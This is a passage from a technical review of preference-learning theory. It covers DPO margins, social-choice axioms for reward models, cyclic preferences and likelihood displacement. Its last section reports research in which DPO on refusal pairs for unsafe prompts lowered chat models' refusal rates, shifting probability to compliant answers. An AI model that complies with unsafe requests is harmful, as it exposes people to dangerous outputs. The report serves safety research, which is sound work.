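where the approximation gap $\mathcal A_\gamma$ is the average of the lowest shifted loss on each pair, divided by $\Phi(-\gamma)$, minus the average of the lowest ranking error on each pair.

The approximation gap reintroduces the original difficulty. If the class can separate a pair by at most 0.01, then with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ the gap is at least 0.99, so the bound still allows almost any error. Disagreement among annotators has a similar effect, even with unlimited capacity. If annotators split 75 to 25 on a pair, then with the same $\gamma$ the bound allows an error of 76%, while the lowest achievable error is 25%.

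Mohri and Zhong's conclusion that a margin is both necessary and sufficient for consistency is too broad. A margin is sufficient only in its hard form, which language models can't satisfy. A margin term in the loss isn't always necessary either, since their positive theorem for finite data concerns the ordinary DPO loss, which has no such term.

### How large a margin can a limited model afford?

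Suppose a class can separate responses by at most $K$ and the target margin $\gamma$ is larger. Even on an easy pair, the shifted loss can't fall below $\Phi(K-\gamma)$. Mohri and Zhong call the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\Phi(K-\gamma)}{\Phi(-\gamma)}$$

the margin-capacity profile of the loss. It is a lower limit on the approximation gap when the class can rank everything correctly, so a smaller value allows a tighter guarantee. For the hinge loss raised to the power $k$, it equals $\big(1-\frac{K}{1+\gamma}\big)^k$. For the logistic loss with a large margin, it is roughly $1-K/\gamma$. With $K = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the exact values are:

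| Target margin $\gamma$ | Logistic | Hinge | Squared hinge | Cubic hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The cubic hinge does best in every row, and Mohri and Zhong conclude that losses which grow faster for wrongly ranked pairs give limited models strictly better guarantees. By their own formula, the profile of these losses tends to 1 as the margin grows, as the last row suggests, although they write that it decays to zero. So for every loss in the table, a margin far beyond the model's capacity makes the guarantee useless. Their approximate formula for the best logistic margin, $K + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\epsilon}{\beta K}$, where $\epsilon$ is the excess loss, is below $K$ whenever $\epsilon$ is less than $\beta K$.

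The ordering of the losses also depends on the guarantee used to compare them. *Minimizing the Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) compares convex losses for linear classifiers by a different guarantee, which relates the classifier's error rate to the best achievable rate of errors and near misses. By that standard, the plain hinge loss is essentially optimal. The profile also considers only pairs with correct labels. If a wrong label leaves a pair with a gap of −4, its hinge loss is 5 and its cubic hinge loss is 125, so a few mislabelled pairs could dominate training with the cubic hinge.

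Mohri and Zhong place IPO next to the squared hinge in their ordering, but their bound for shifted losses does not cover it. The bound requires a loss that never rises as the gap grows, and IPO's squared loss rises again once the gap exceeds its target.

### Structure-aware DPO

A uniform margin demands as much separation between near-synonyms as between a good answer and a bad one. Mohri and Zhong's method, SA-DPO, makes the margin proportional to how different the responses are:

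$$\mathcal L_{\text{SA-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)-\tau\,\Delta(y_w,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $\tau$ sets the scale, and $\Delta$ is a distance between the two responses. In the main experiments, $\Delta$ is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the vectors a separate model uses to represent their meaning. The accompanying theorem covers a different version of this objective, which divides each pair's loss by $\Phi$ evaluated at minus the pair's margin.

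Two answers that differ only in a dose or a "not" may have very similar embeddings. SA-DPO would then require almost no margin between them, even though the difference could matter for safety. Mohri and Zhong mention that the margin could instead be proportional to the reward gap under a teacher model. This would avoid the problem, but only if the teacher already scores such pairs correctly.

They compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that drops the reference policy and adds a fixed margin. They trained Llama 3 8B on 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and Qwen2.5 7B on a smaller dataset, Argilla's DPO-Mix-7k. For both models they used LoRA, which keeps the original network fixed and trains a small set of added weights. They set SimPO's margin to 0.7 and chose $\tau$ so that SA-DPO's average margin was about the same. The table shows the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly,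 averaged over five runs, for pairs below and above the median distance between responses.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dissimilar responses | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| Llama, similar responses | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama, most ambiguous 20% | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen, dissimilar responses | 77.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Qwen, similar responses | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

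They also tested the Qwen models on 200 conversational prompts, and PairRM, a model trained to compare responses, ranked SA-DPO's answer above DPO's 58.5% of the time. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 65%. They report no such comparison with SimPO.

SA-DPO ranks held-out pairs better than DPO in all of these tests, but the pattern doesn't fit the explanation well. The largest gain over DPO, 11 points, is on the most ambiguous pairs. Mohri and Zhong say the smaller margin on those pairs prevents overfitting. That could explain a gain over SimPO, but DPO has no margin to reduce. When two responses are at zero distance, the SA-DPO loss equals the DPO loss.

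To test near-synonyms directly, Mohri and Zhong ran a smaller experiment in which they trained Llama 3 8B on 100 pairs of almost identical responses. DPO's loss levelled off at 0.17, while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. They attribute DPO's higher loss to the margin it enforces on identical pairs. Yet SA-DPO, which was supposed to relax the separation, separated the responses by about 6.3, compared with about 1.7 for DPO. Both figures are also evidence against the theorem's relevance, because they show that an 8-billion-parameter model with a small adapter can separate near-identical responses by a wide margin.

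To test the ordering of losses, Mohri and Zhong trained a smaller adapter on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with a margin of 1. The final ranking accuracy was 71.6% with the logistic loss, 94.5% with IPO and 99.7% with the cubic hinge. They don't specify whether they measured this on training pairs or new ones, but they probably used training pairs, because 99.7% would be implausible on new human judgements. In that case, the adapter had enough capacity to rank nearly all the pairs correctly, so the logistic loss's lower accuracy after the same 550 training steps was due to how training proceeded rather than limited capacity.

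Two more runs would test whether adapting the margin to the responses matters. One would add a constant margin of 0.7 to DPO but keep the reference policy, which SimPO removes when it adds a margin. The other would shuffle SA-DPO's margins at random among the training pairs. If SA-DPO did as well with shuffled margins, the distance between responses would not be the reason for its gains.

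## Does a more expressive reward model fix the aggregation of differing preferences?

A more expressive reward model can keep training from reversing a preference that every annotator shares, at least on a given dataset. That problem comes from having too few parameters, but two others do not. The Bradley-Terry fit can still contradict the majority preference, and the model still cannot represent cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) because it gives each response a single score.

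Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual rankings into a collective one, judges voting rules by axioms, or conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Researchers have applied two of them to reward models:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every annotator prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking of the responses agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards produce that ranking.

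Every standard voting rule satisfies the first when it is free to output any ranking. Only some satisfy the second.

### When every response has its own reward

Start with a tabular reward model, which can give each response any score. Let $w_{ab}$ be the share of annotators who prefer response $a$ to response $b$, and suppose that they compare all pairs equally often. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to $r_a$ to zero gives

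$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b) \;=\; \sum_{b\neq a} w_{ab}.$$

The right-hand side is the average number of responses that an annotator ranks below $a$, which voting theorists call the Borda count. The left-hand side is the expected number of comparisons that $a$ wins under the model. If we add one half to both sides, for a comparison of $a$ with itself, the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of the reward for every response. A response with a higher Borda count therefore gets a higher reward. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, credit this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

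The reward satisfies Pareto optimality because it increases with Borda count. If every annotator ranks $a$ above $b$, then each annotator ranks $a$ above $b$ and everything they rank below $b$. The Borda count of $a$ is therefore at least 1 higher than that of $b$, so $a$ gets a higher reward.

The condition that annotators compare all pairs matters. Take four responses and these annotators:

| Share of annotators | Ranking, best first |
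|---|---|
| 40% | $c, a, b, d$ |
| 40% | $a, b, d, c$ |
| 10% | $a, b, c, d$ |
| 10% | $d, c, a, b$ |

Suppose everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, but the dataset contains only comparisons of $a$ with $c$, $c$ with $d$, and $b$ with $d$. People split evenly on the first two pairs, so the model gives $a$, $c$ and $d$ equal rewards. But 90% prefer $b$ to $d$, so it gives $b$ a reward 2.2 higher than the others, including $a$. Collecting the missing comparisons would prevent this, but more capacity wouldn't, because the model can already score each response independently.

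A Bradley-Terry fit can violate majority consistency even with complete data. If three annotators out of five rank $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ last, and the other two rank $b$ first, $c$ second and $a$ last, the majority prefers $a$ to $b$, $a$ to $c$ and $b$ to $c$. Yet the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for $a$, 1.55 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. The fit puts $b$ first because nobody ranks it last. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since $b$ is arguably the better compromise, but the model's size does not cause it.

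### How a linear reward reverses a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues studied limited reward models. They describe each response by a fixed vector of features, such as the output of a frozen language model, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features, $r_\theta(y) = \langle\theta, \mathbf{x}_y\rangle$. In their setup, each annotator's ranking also comes from some weighted sum of the features, so a linear reward can match any one annotator perfectly.

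Their counterexample starts with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with features $(2,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. A majority of the annotators, here two thirds, ranks them in that order, and the rest rank them in reverse. The best Bradley-Terry fit is $\theta \approx (0.47, 0)$. Because the three feature vectors don't lie on a line, a linear reward can produce any gaps between the responses' rewards, so restricting the reward to be linear causes no problem yet.

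The next table adds a near-duplicate of each response, at a distance of about 0.1, and gives a newly calculated fit. The two middle columns show the scores that generate each group's ranking.

| Response | Features | Score for the majority, weights $(1,4)$ | Score for the minority, weights $(-1,0)$ | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $(2, 1)$ | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0.93 |
| $a'$ | $(1.9, 1)$ | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
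| $b$ | $(1, 1)$ | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.51 |
| $b'$ | $(0.9, 1)$ | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| $c'$ | $(-0.1, 0.05)$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| $c$ | $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both groups prefer $c'$ to $c$, but the fitted reward, with $\theta \approx (0.42, 0.09)$, puts $c$ ahead. This also violates majority consistency, because the majority's own ranking is linear and agrees with the majority on every pair. (Ge and colleagues print the majority's weights as $(1,1)$, which would rank $c$ above $c'$. Weights such as $(1,4)$ give the ranking they describe.)

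The other comparisons determine $\theta$ almost entirely. They favour a positive first weight, but $c'$ has a slightly lower first feature than $c$. If all the annotators agreed, training could scale up $\theta$ until it separated every pair correctly. Disagreement prevents this because a large $\theta$ gives near-certain predictions on contested pairs, which incur a high loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the effect to a finite budget. Pairs whose features lie far apart, or differ in a common direction, have the most influence over how training uses this budget. The features of $c$ and $c'$ are only 0.11 apart, so their unanimous comparison has little influence on $\theta$.

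Ge and colleagues prove that the same construction works for a broad family of convex losses, including the hinge loss. A larger model does fix this particular example, because a cubic polynomial in the two features can give the six responses any combination of rewards. This restores the tabular case and its guarantee of unanimity.

A more basic limitation is that a linear reward can never rank a response first if that response's features lie strictly inside the region spanned by the others. In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, three annotators each put a different extreme response first and all put the same compromise second. A majority prefers the compromise to each of the other responses, but no choice of $\theta$ ranks it first, while a quadratic reward that peaks at the compromise would.

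### Larger models and larger counterexamples

Hollender and Kraiczy asked whether some fixed increase in expressiveness would restore Pareto optimality for every dataset. They proved that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can still reverse a unanimous preference. So can neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, for some finite limit on the weights. In both proofs they fix the model class first and then build a dataset on which it fails, as in the earlier result that any fixed model fails on some dataset.

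The proof for polynomials of degree $d$ uses two groups of annotators. Two thirds prefer responses with a higher first feature and one third prefer those with a higher second feature. They disagree about every pair except one, $c_0$ and $c_1$, where $c_0$ is slightly higher on both features. The construction then has four steps:

1. Treat $c_0$ and $c_1$ as a single response at the origin, and find the best free rewards for all the responses. These turn out to be unique.
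2. Place the other responses so that the simple function $-x-y$ gives each of them exactly its best reward. Put $d+1$ of them on each of $d$ parallel lines that miss the origin.
3. Show that no other polynomial of degree $d$ fits as well. The difference between two such polynomials would be zero at $d+1$ points on each line, and therefore zero along every line. That forces it to be a multiple of a product of $d$ factors, one for each line. It must also be zero at the origin, where none of the factors is, so it is zero everywhere.
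4. Move $c_0$ away from the origin by a tiny amount. The best polynomial changes only slightly, so near the origin it still falls as both features rise, and $c_0$ gets a lower reward than $c_1$.

The other responses therefore determine all the polynomial's coefficients, and at one point its slope has the opposite sign to the one the annotators agree on.

For neural networks, the target function has $d$ linear pieces, each steeper than the last. Each hidden unit can create only one fold, so a network with $d$ units needs all of them to reproduce the slopes. Hollender and Kraiczy put enough responses on each piece that at least three must fall within a single linear region of any competing network. Three points that don't lie on a line determine the slope there, so matching the slopes leaves no unit to bend the function near the unanimous pair.

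The counterexamples grow with the model. These counts follow from the formulas in the two proofs, which may not be the smallest possible:

| Reward class, two features | Parameters | Responses in the counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Polynomial, degree 10 | 66 | 112 |
| Network, width 2 | 9 | 27 |
| Network, width 10 | 41 | 1,683 |
| Network, width 100 | 401 | 1,515,303 |

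Every row has more responses than parameters. Real preference datasets usually have far fewer responses than the reward model has parameters, so the theorems don't show that a large reward model fitted to such a dataset would reverse a unanimous preference in it. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that similar results hold for deeper networks and for transformers, but nobody has proved this.

The harm also depends on who the annotators are. Unanimous pairs are rare in a large pool, but Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind a few written principles in place of annotators, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on judgements made against a list of principles. A violation then means that a less helpful and more toxic response gets the higher reward. This reading assumes that each principle corresponds to a direction in the model's feature space, which is at best approximately true.

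The reversed pairs in these proofs have nearly identical features, so the reward gaps are small, but a small gap can still affect the policy. In the six-response example, the gap of 0.04 would multiply the odds of the worse response by about 1.5 at $\beta = 0.1$. Responses with nearly identical features can also differ substantially in their consequences, as with the two drug doses discussed earlier.

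### Would a different rule help?

The surrogate loss is only one cause of Pareto violations. Ge and colleagues study a rule that minimises the ranking error itself by choosing the linear reward that contradicts the fewest individual judgements. They show that this rule satisfies majority consistency but can still violate Pareto optimality. When a model can produce only some rankings, the one with the fewest errors overall may misorder a pair that everyone ranks the same way.

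With a suitable loss, a linear rule that counts only the majority's view of each pair can achieve majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that no such rule can guarantee Pareto optimality. Their proof uses a compromise response that beats every other response by a majority but that no linear reward can rank first. The rule must therefore rank some other response first. Whichever one it chooses, there is a set of annotators with the same majority preference on every pair who all prefer the compromise to that response.

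Ge and colleagues therefore designed a rule that uses both kinds of information and doesn't minimise a loss. It fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the remaining responses in order of how many others they beat in a pairwise majority vote, starting with the most. It picks the first response that some linear reward could place there while preserving every unanimous preference and the positions already filled. The rule satisfies both axioms.

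The rule requires a lot of computation. Each check is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and ranking 2,000 responses could take about two million of them. The rule also requires the majority's preference on every pair, but in practice annotators compare only a small fraction of pairs. Finally, it relies on each annotator's ranking being linear in the features. Without that assumption, there may be no linear reward that agrees with every unanimous preference, in which case the rule returns nothing.

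### Adding a correction for each response

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop the assumption about annotators. They add a separate correction, or slack, to the linear reward of each response:

$$r(y) = \langle\theta,\mathbf{x}_y\rangle + \varepsilon_y.$$

A single linear program then finds the smallest total correction that orders every unanimous pair and every majority pair correctly by at least a fixed margin. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, the method first breaks it by dropping majority pairs, never unanimous ones, so the program always has a solution.

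The corrections let the reward take a separate value for each training response. New responses have no corrections, so only the linear part of the reward can score them, and that part can still violate the axioms.

Minimising the correction doesn't even guarantee a good linear part. In one of Nasipuri and colleagues' examples, four responses have a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the only annotator ranks the third response first, then the second, the fourth and the first. The smallest total correction comes with a negative weight, which reverses four of the six pairs, although a positive weight would reverse only two. This happens because a positive weight scores the outlier at 60 far above the two responses the annotator prefers to it, and fixing that needs a large correction. A second version of the method therefore adds a penalty for each pair that the linear part orders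 wrongly or separates by too little.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the methods on the Habermas Machine dataset, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 groups and described the statements by 768 features. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the linear part alone put in the wrong order.

| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs |
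|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24 | 22.71 | 17.51 |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65 | 1.91 | 1.59 |
| With penalty on the linear part | 0.44 | 1.72 | 1.39 |

The improvement is large, but the percentages are for the same comparisons the methods used for fitting, so they don't show how often the linear rewards would violate the axioms on new statements.

The two kinds of violation probably have different causes. Each person ranked all four statements, so a tabular Bradley-Terry fit would not reverse any unanimous preference. The unanimity violations (2.24%) must therefore come from the linear form or from incomplete training. A tabular fit could still contradict some majority preferences because it ranks statements by Borda count, so some of the majority violations (22.71%) may have nothing to do with capacity. Fitting a tabular Bradley-Terry model to the same rankings would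 show how many.

### Changing the comparisons instead of the model

Hollender and Kraiczy's own remedy is to change the data while keeping the linear reward and the usual loss. With a linear reward, a comparison affects training only through the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. They prove that Pareto optimality holds if these differences have equal length and point in all directions equally often, and at least two annotators have different weights. The guarantee covers all possible pairs of responses, including those nobody compared.

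With such data, an annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of $\theta$ and its angle to that annotator's weights, and the contribution falls as the angle shrinks. Suppose the fitted $\theta$ gave a negative reward to some direction that every annotator likes. Turning $\theta$ towards that direction by a suitable amount, without changing its length, would reduce its angle to every annotator's weights. The loss would fall, so the original $\theta$ could not have minimized it.

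Both conditions on the data matter. Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality can fail when the directions are uniform but the lengths vary smoothly with direction, as they would around an ellipse. Developers could equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Uniform directions are harder to arrange, because responses from a real language model are unlikely to differ equally in all 768 directions of an embedding, and some directions may not correspond to any pair of plausible texts. Reweighting cannot help in directions where the data contain no comparisons. The theorem also assumes a continuous spread of directions, and no result yet gives the number of comparisons needed to approximate one closely enough.

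Even this ideal dataset does not give majority consistency. Suppose 51% of annotators share one set of weights and 49% share another. Majority consistency requires the reward to follow the 51% exactly, and to switch completely if two in a hundred annotators change sides. The fitted reward lies between the two groups' preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this axiom is desirable here, and a reward between the two seems more sensible for a model that has to serve both groups.

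### Preferences that run in a circle

So far, every annotator and every majority has had a consistent ranking, but majorities need not have one. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, another third in the order 2, 3, 1, and the rest in the order 3, 1, 2. Then two thirds prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. The group's preferences have no best response, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent.

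No scalar reward can reproduce these win rates, because they fail the triangle test described earlier. Their log-odds sum to $3\log 2 \approx 2.08$ instead of zero. The best scalar reward gives all three responses the same score and so predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss per pair is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicts the true win rate of two thirds. Neither a larger scalar reward model nor more data can remove this gap of 0.057.

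Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate this kind of loss from the loss due to a limited representation. Their reward model first maps each response to an embedding and then computes a score from the embedding alone, so responses with the same embedding get the same reward. Let $\bar p$ be the true share of annotators who prefer one response to the other, and $\tilde p$ the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that have the same two embeddings. With $d$ for the divergence between two coin flips, as before, the excess loss splits exactly:

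$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[d(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[d(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y')))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

The embedding loss arises when the embedding merges responses that annotators treat differently, and a richer embedding can reduce it. The agreement cost measures how far the reward is from fitting the preferences that remain after merging. If those preferences contain a cycle, even the best possible reward has a positive agreement cost.

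Dong and colleagues illustrate the split with the same cycle of two-thirds majorities. One embedding merges responses 1 and 3, and the other keeps all three apart. After merging, response 2 loses to response 1 two thirds of the time and beats response 3 two thirds of the time, which averages to 50%. The cycle disappears from view. The resulting losses, averaged over the three pairs, are:

| Embedding | Embedding loss | Lowest agreement cost | Total |
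|---|---|---|---|
| Merges responses 1 and 3 | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Keeps all three apart | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Here the richer embedding leaves the total loss unchanged and only moves loss from one term to the other. More generally, a richer embedding cannot raise the best attainable loss if it preserves every distinction that a coarser one makes, because a reward built on it need not use the extra detail. Dong and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which both the smallest and the largest representations can be suboptimal. They prove a lower bound on each term, and one bound never rises with dimension while the other never falls. These bounds do not imply that the best total loss is lowest at an intermediate dimension.

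### What the tests found

Dong and colleagues measured both terms on synthetic preferences with built-in cycles and on three human datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). They represented the items in the human datasets with pretrained sentence encoders and varied the embedding dimension.

As the dimension rose, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, although this finding is only tentative for MT-Bench.

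If each embedding preserves the distinctions of the smaller ones, as the synthetic embeddings do by construction, then with exact fitting the total would fall or stay level as the dimension increases. The limits of scalar rewards alone therefore can't explain an intermediate minimum, and the fitting procedure is the likely cause. In the reward-model tests, the researchers fitted one score for each group of merged responses by gradient descent with a shrinking step size, and higher dimensions have more scores to fit. In the DPO tests, they averaged the implicit rewards of a fixed policy within each group instead of retraining the policy for each embedding, so those rewards were not adapted to the finer embedding. Running the reward-model fits to convergence would show whether the intermediate minimum remains.

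A moderate embedding could still be the best choice in practice because of estimation error. The experiments don't measure this error because they evaluate the fit on the full dataset.

Dong and colleagues also argue that training the embedding and the reward together won't find the best balance. In their model of joint training, each round multiplies the probability of every response by a factor that grows with its reward, and the process can settle only when the remaining responses have equal rewards. This result depends heavily on the update rule, because standard RLHF, with its KL penalty, can settle while the rewards still differ.

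### Models that compare responses directly

Removing the error that comes from fitting differing preferences with one score per response requires a different kind of output. A general preference model takes two responses and returns the probability that annotators prefer the first. These probabilities don't have to come from differences between scores, so the model can represent a cycle, such as A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

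Two coordinates for each response are enough to fit these cyclic preferences, which a scalar reward model of any size can't fit. The model can place the three responses 120 degrees apart on a circle and set the log-odds of preferring one to another to 0.80 times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. The log-odds for each step around the cycle are then $0.80 \times 0.87 \approx 0.69$, which gives the two-thirds majorities.

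A developer then needs a new training goal, because there is no reward to maximise. In 2024, Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which aims for a policy whose responses annotators prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. Hollender and Kraiczy note that this matches a much older voting rule, Fishburn's maximal lotteries, which assigns each candidate a probability of winning. For the three-response cycle, the solution is to give each response with probability one third.

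Nash learning and RLHF give different results when the reference policy favors one response. Suppose it gives response 1 with probability 0.8 and the other two with probability 0.1 each. A scalar reward fitted to the cycle gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF leaves this policy unchanged. Yet annotators would prefer response 3 to the policy's output about 62% of the time. A general preference model can represent this preference, and Nash learning without a penalty would move the policy to equal probabilities.

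General preference models aren't restricted to a scalar output, but they still have a limited number of parameters. To represent an arbitrary table of preferences among $n$ responses, a model like the one on the circle can need about $n$ coordinates for each response. With fewer than it needs, it has to fit some pairs less accurately in order to fit others, as a linear reward does.

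## How does training on some responses change the others?

Training on a preference pair also changes the probabilities of other responses, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. To first order, a gradient step on one example changes the output on another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients. This coupling can make a preferred response less likely, even when some policy in the model class fits every preference. It can also improve behaviour on prompts outside the dataset.

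### The effect of a single step

Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the loss on one training example. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $\theta$ by $\theta - \eta\nabla\ell$. Let $f(\theta)$ be any other output of the model, such as the log-probability of a response to a different prompt. A first-order expansion gives

$$f(\theta - \eta\nabla\ell) - f(\theta) = -\eta\,\langle\nabla f, \nabla\ell\rangle + O(\eta^2).$$

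In a tabular class, outputs on different prompts depend on different parameters, so the inner product is zero and nothing spreads.

For DPO, write $a$ and $b$ for the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, and $g$ for the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the wrong preference. The step moves $\theta$ by $\eta\beta g(a-b)$, so to first order

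$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) = \eta\beta g\,\big(\|a\|^2 - \langle a,b\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} = \eta\beta g\,\|a-b\|^2.$$

The second change is never negative, so a small step doesn't narrow the gap between the two responses. The first change is negative whenever $\langle a,b\rangle$ exceeds $\|a\|^2$. Both responses then become less likely, and the rejected one falls faster. If $\langle a,b\rangle$ exceeds $\|b\|^2$ instead, both become more likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this effect gradient entanglement and warns that it can make unsafe responses more likely.

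Neither can happen if every response has its own logit. A step on one pair then raises the preferred response's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and doesn't change the others, so the preferred response always gains probability.

### A wider gap and a lower probability

In a small example, one prompt has three possible responses: "No", "Never" and "Yes". Each response $y$ has a fixed vector $v_y$, and the policy gives it a probability proportional to $\exp\langle\theta, v_y\rangle$. The last layer of a language model works this way, and $\theta$ corresponds to the hidden vector that the network computes for the prompt. Training uses $\beta = 1$ and starts at $\theta = (0,0)$, where all three responses are equally likely. The data compare only "No" with "Never", and 88% of annotators prefer "No", which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.

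The gradient of a response's log-probability is $v_y$ minus the average vector under the policy. The average cancels in $a - b$, so every step moves $\theta$ in the direction $v_{\text{No}} - v_{\text{Never}} = (1,-1)$.

| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | $(-1, 0)$ | $(-2, 1)$ | $(2, 0)$ |
| Inner product with $(1,-1)$ | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Initial rate of change of log-probability | −0.33 | −2.33 | +2.67 |
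| Probability before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability after training | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Probability after training, separate logits | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The first coordinate roughly measures agreement, and "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving away from "Never" means moving towards "Yes". DPO reaches exactly the right gap between "No" and "Never", but the policy now answers "Yes" 95% of the time.

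Limited capacity does not cause this change, because the three vectors don't lie on a line, so two parameters can express any distribution that gives all three responses positive probability. For example, $\theta = (-\tfrac13, -\tfrac73)$ gives the probabilities in the last row. Every $\theta$ with $\theta_1 - \theta_2 = 2$ minimises the loss, and gradient descent finds the one nearest its starting point. Adding more comparisons of "No" with "Never" would not change the result, whereas adding comparisons that include "Yes" would, because the class contains a policy that fits all of them.

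### Likelihood displacement in language models

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when training lowers the preference loss but also the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

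Earlier researchers had blamed several factors, including limited model capacity, long responses and large datasets. Razin and colleagues removed most of these by training on a single prompt with one-token responses in each run. Each prompt contains a statement that the model has to agree or disagree with. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during DPO, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

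| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

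A large fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always harmful. When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell nearly to zero, but versions of "Yes" that differ only in a capital letter or a leading space became notably more likely. Probability shifted to responses with the opposite meaning mainly when the preferred and rejected responses were similar, as in the three-response example.

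For longer responses, the network computes a hidden vector before each token. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure from these vectors, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors along the preferred response and $H_l$ the sum along the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

A high score predicts that the preferred response will lose probability. The formula matches the form of the earlier condition that $\langle a,b\rangle$ exceeds $\|a\|^2$. Its derivation treats every hidden vector as a free parameter, as if the network below the last layer could compute anything, so the prediction doesn't depend on that part of the network being small.

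To test the score, the researchers trained models on sets of 512 comparisons from different parts of the CHES ranking. Training on sets with higher scores lowered the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on sets with low scores raised it. Neither the edit distance between the responses nor the inner product of their final hidden vectors predicted the drop. CHES partly measures length, because nearly all inner products between hidden vectors are positive. A rejected response longer than the preferred one therefore tends to produce a high score.

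### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts, a model wrote two responses. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

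On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded compliance over refusal. The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training favored one refusal over the other, but both became less likely, and the probability they lost shifted to answers that complied.

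Picking the winner at random in same-type pairs gave similar results, so the damage doesn't require a real preference between the two refusals. With unlimited random labels, DPO's loss would be lowest when the two refusals had equal implicit rewards, so the harm came from fitting a finite sample.

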